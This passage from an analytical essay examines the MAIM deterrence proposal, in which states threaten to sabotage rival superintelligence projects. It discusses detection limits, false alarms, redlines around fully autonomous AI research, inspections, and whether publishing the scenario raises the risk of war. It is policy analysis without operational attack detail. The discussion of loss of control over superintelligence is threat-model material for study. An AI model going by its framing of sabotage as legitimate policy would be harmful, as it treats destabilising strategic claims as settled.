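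Fearon also objects more generally that if an author may give superintelligence any power that the laws of physics allow, no defence can ever be good enough. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all such research everywhere. Racing to build the machine would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. Rendall and colleagues' comparison of people to gorillas counts against Fearon, because our failure to think of a way to disarm a nuclear power is poor evidence that none exists. Fearon gives good reasons to think that no leader could be confident of disarming one, but he cannot prove that it is impossible, or that every leader would find his reasons convincing.

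### What superiority buys in a limited war

Even without a way to disarm its enemies, the owner of a superintelligence might have much better conventional weapons and a far larger economy. Judging by past wars, these advantages would give it less control than one might expect. The United States had a great technological advantage in Vietnam and Afghanistan but left both without defeating its enemies, who cared more about the outcome and could wait.

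Nuclear weapons make superiority count for even less. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but the United States, despite its superiority in warheads, tanks and aircraft, has not persuaded it to give up its nuclear programme. Fearon compares war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can therefore win even if it is weaker.

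Better technology can still decide who holds a piece of land. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon thinks China could use AI-enhanced targeting against American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses AGI would generally favour the defence once both sides had it, because attackers have to cross open ground. These military effects are serious, but they fall well short of a monopoly on power. If Beijing expected nothing worse from an American superintelligence, it would have much less reason to risk a nuclear war to stop it.

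### Could rivals see the project in time?

The claim that rivals could find and damage an AI project is easier to defend, at least for now. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They also say that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, which lets capable states get at the companies' secrets.

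Lax security helps spies, but it also makes a monopoly harder to keep. A rival that can see inside a project can often copy it, and Rendall and colleagues cite writers who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. The rival might lack the chips to run what it stole, so a company with poor security could still give its country a decisive lead. Even so, supporters of MAIM can't assume that spying is easy for sabotage but hard for theft.

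*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks himself edits, argues that spies might misinterpret what they saw. They can count chips and data centres, but they could miss progress that comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had cost much less to develop than its American rivals, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. American analysts could also overestimate China's progress. If they saw China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, they might conclude that it was close to superintelligence.

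Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is really making a bid for superintelligence. The intelligence services detect 90% of real bids, but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. The probability that an alarm is genuine is

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

About two in three alarms would be false, and the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be roughly 63%. If a government considered domination by a rival ten times as bad as the likely consequences of a strike, it would attack whenever the probability that the rival was seeking domination was above 10%. Since that probability would be about one in three after an alarm, the government would act on every alarm, and most of its attacks would hit a country that was not trying to dominate anyone.

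The warning might also come too late. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says such a regime assumes that at some level of progress outsiders can both notice the project and stop it. He thought a recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. *AI 2027* allows about four months for this step, or less than four weeks at its fastest pace. Four months is enough time for an already prepared cyberattack but gives governments little time to agree on what they are seeing.

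Hendrycks and Khoja propose the recursion as a "redline", an act that would provoke sabotage. They define it as fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to AI that assists human researchers. But companies may move gradually from assisted to fully autonomous research, and Rendall and colleagues think AI coding tools already show the early stages of this shift. From outside, the data centre could look much the same before and after the company crosses the redline.

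Supporters of the strategy reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on infrastructure without specifying how bad it would have to be, and nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack. This is only weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. An AI company automating the work of its last few human researchers would also be harder to notice than a blackout.

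Hendrycks and Khoja's claims about attribution are also in tension. They argue that MAIM does not require the victim to know who sabotaged its project, because the risk of sabotage deters either way. But they also want states to start with small acts of sabotage that communicate "rising discomfort". A government that does not know who damaged its data centre cannot tell who is uncomfortable or what would satisfy them, and it might not even realise that the damage was deliberate.

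Inspections could solve part of this problem. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher with another essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that outside signals alone can show what computing power is used for. He suggests that countries account for how they use their chips, so that inspectors could focus on unexplained use. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic about this kind of arms control, because civilian and military AI are so similar that inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems visibly distinct, for example with special hardware or watermarks. That would make weapons easier to count, but a general research model could still be classed as civilian until it was too late.

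### Would a rival attack?

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would work. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do the same if it had clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

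China may also have better options than sabotage. In his essay for the 2025 collection, Karl Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans develop AGI first, steal what it could and concentrate on using it better. Sabotage would then destroy the research that China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could effectively use an AGI owned by a private company. If Beijing thinks this way, war is less likely, but so is the sabotage that is supposed to deter the United States.

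In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who later wrote with Rendall, argue that any such deterrence would be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms would keep changing what states had to watch. They also worry that deterrence could make AI more dangerous, since each country would want systems that strongly favoured its own side and policed its rivals. But they accept that racing raises the risk of escalation too. Hendrycks and Khoja stress this point, complaining that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any contest over superintelligence would bring. They are right to compare MAIM with an unmanaged race rather than with peace. That comparison doesn't settle whether MAIM would do better than a negotiated slowdown, though they argue that such an agreement would also need a credible threat behind it.

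### When belief is enough

Mueller expects no AGI before the 2030s, but thinks that stability depends more on what leaders believe about the technology than on how fast it is approaching. A sound bank can fail because its customers think it will. Similarly, a government that mistakenly thought a rival was about to gain a monopoly could launch the attack that the conditional predicts, even though its condition had not been met.

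Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance over the next decade that a country really comes close to a monopoly on superintelligence, and that a rival would then attack half the time. That gives a 5% chance of an attack. Suppose also that if no country comes close, there is still a 20% chance that a rival wrongly thinks one has, and that it would then attack a quarter of the time. This adds

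0.9 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 4.5%

Nearly half of the 9.5% total danger comes from futures in which nobody was close to a monopoly, and an analyst who considered only the first route would miss that part.

AI Frontiers also describes a spiral of fear in which each side reasons that the other will attack if it thinks superintelligence is close, and therefore wants to attack first. This doesn't require a superintelligence either, only two governments that each suspect the other of believing one is close. Fearon thinks a planned surprise attack is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis that starts for another reason, when each side already fears that the other will strike. Rendall and colleagues add that a secret cyberattack could leave one side unaware that its forces were compromised, so both might enter a war expecting to win.

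Belief in a race to superintelligence can bring it closer. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Unlike the original Manhattan Project, which was secret, this recommendation was public. Rendall and colleagues think China might feel compelled to start racing if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. If the race then produced AGI, that would seem to confirm the commission's fears, even though those fears had helped cause it.

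MAIM implies that a national crash programme is also a bid that rivals would want to sabotage. The recommendation was not a government decision, and Washington's sales of advanced chips to China do not suggest that it is preparing for such a contest. But President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese analysts have to decide which of these signals to take seriously.

### Studying beliefs without strengthening them

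The policy step depends on what governments believe about superintelligence, and researchers can study those beliefs now, although nobody can yet examine a superintelligence itself. They can read officials' speeches and military writings, and check whether a government hides its AI research or restricts it as the nuclear powers restricted their bomb programmes. Rendall and colleagues do some of this, and find that secrecy and controls like those of the nuclear arms race are not yet visible in AI. They acknowledge that they can judge Chinese intentions only from what China says and does in public.

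The results would be useful even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. If Chinese leaders wrongly believed that the United States was about to gain a monopoly on it, a direct line between the two governments or evidence that Chinese submarines were safe might prevent a war. If they had no such belief, an American announcement that MAIM was already in force might create it.

The first reason to publish the scenario is that a threat can deter only people who know about it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that someone may always fail to hear about it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies spy on their rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it anyway, so MAIM gives them few new ideas. Publication also allowed critics such as Fearon to explain why a monopoly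 might not defeat nuclear deterrence.

Sarah Kreps offers another reason for openness. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states have to guess at each other's abilities, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage disagrees about speed, because competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Her argument for transparency can still hold, because publishing information about the technology does not require anyone to build it faster.

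The case against publishing is that readers may remember the frightening premise and forget the condition. Hendrycks and Khoja describe what could happen "if" one state attains sole access to superhuman AI scientists. An AI Frontiers essay, though a careful critique of MAIM, drops the "if" when it paraphrases the original paper, giving the first step as "Monopoly control of superintelligence is coming". Vandermolen did the same with nanotechnology. Officials who read only a summary are even more likely to miss the condition.

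Publication could also make an attack seem more legitimate. Hendrycks and Khoja want sabotage against a bid for superintelligence to become more accepted, and argue that states could consider such a bid an act of war. So they are trying to change the beliefs that MAIM depends on as well as describe them. If they succeed, a government that mistakes an ordinary data centre for part of such a bid will find it easier to justify attacking it.

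The earlier figures give a rough estimate of the effect of publication. If it raised the chance of a mistaken belief from 20% to 30%, the total danger would rise from 9.5% to 11.75%. If it also led governments to set up hotlines and inspections that made an attack a fifth less likely in every case, the danger would fall back to 9.4%, almost the same as without publication. With slightly better inspections, publication would reduce the danger overall.

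An author can reduce the harm by printing the best arguments against a monopoly next to the scenario. But this could weaken MAIM's deterrent, because a rival that accepted Fearon's argument would be less afraid of an American project and so less willing to sabotage it. The Americans would have less reason to race if they accepted it too. If only Beijing accepted it, however, Washington might go ahead, and neither government would then be doing much about the danger that nobody could control the resulting superintelligence.

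### From a paper to policy

As of late 2026, no government appears to have adopted MAIM, though the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, has urged policymakers to implement it. In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues describe the feasibility of sabotage as still disputed. They favour cooperation on AI safety and want countries to share even unilateral safety research with rivals, because no country gains if another loses control of its AI.

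In November, Wang wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". Anyone in Beijing who accepted the argument would then have had to ask whether the data centres of his new employer, Meta, were a threat to China.

Much of the MAIM proposal would be useful even if superintelligence never came. Talks about which AI projects each side finds threatening, and ways to verify what a data centre is doing, could prevent a war over a mistaken belief. Preparations for sabotage are harder to justify on those grounds, since they could cause the crisis they are meant to prevent.

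The advice on data centres depends most on the antecedent. MAIM works only if they stay vulnerable, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting them in ways a rival might see as a drastic escalation. The original strategy also favours building them far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer civilians. Mueller, by contrast, lists hardening, concealment and spare capacity among the ways to discourage an attack. He also notes that either country might strike the other's AI industry during a war over Taiwan, for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Data centres left vulnerable for MAIM would also be easier to attack in that war.
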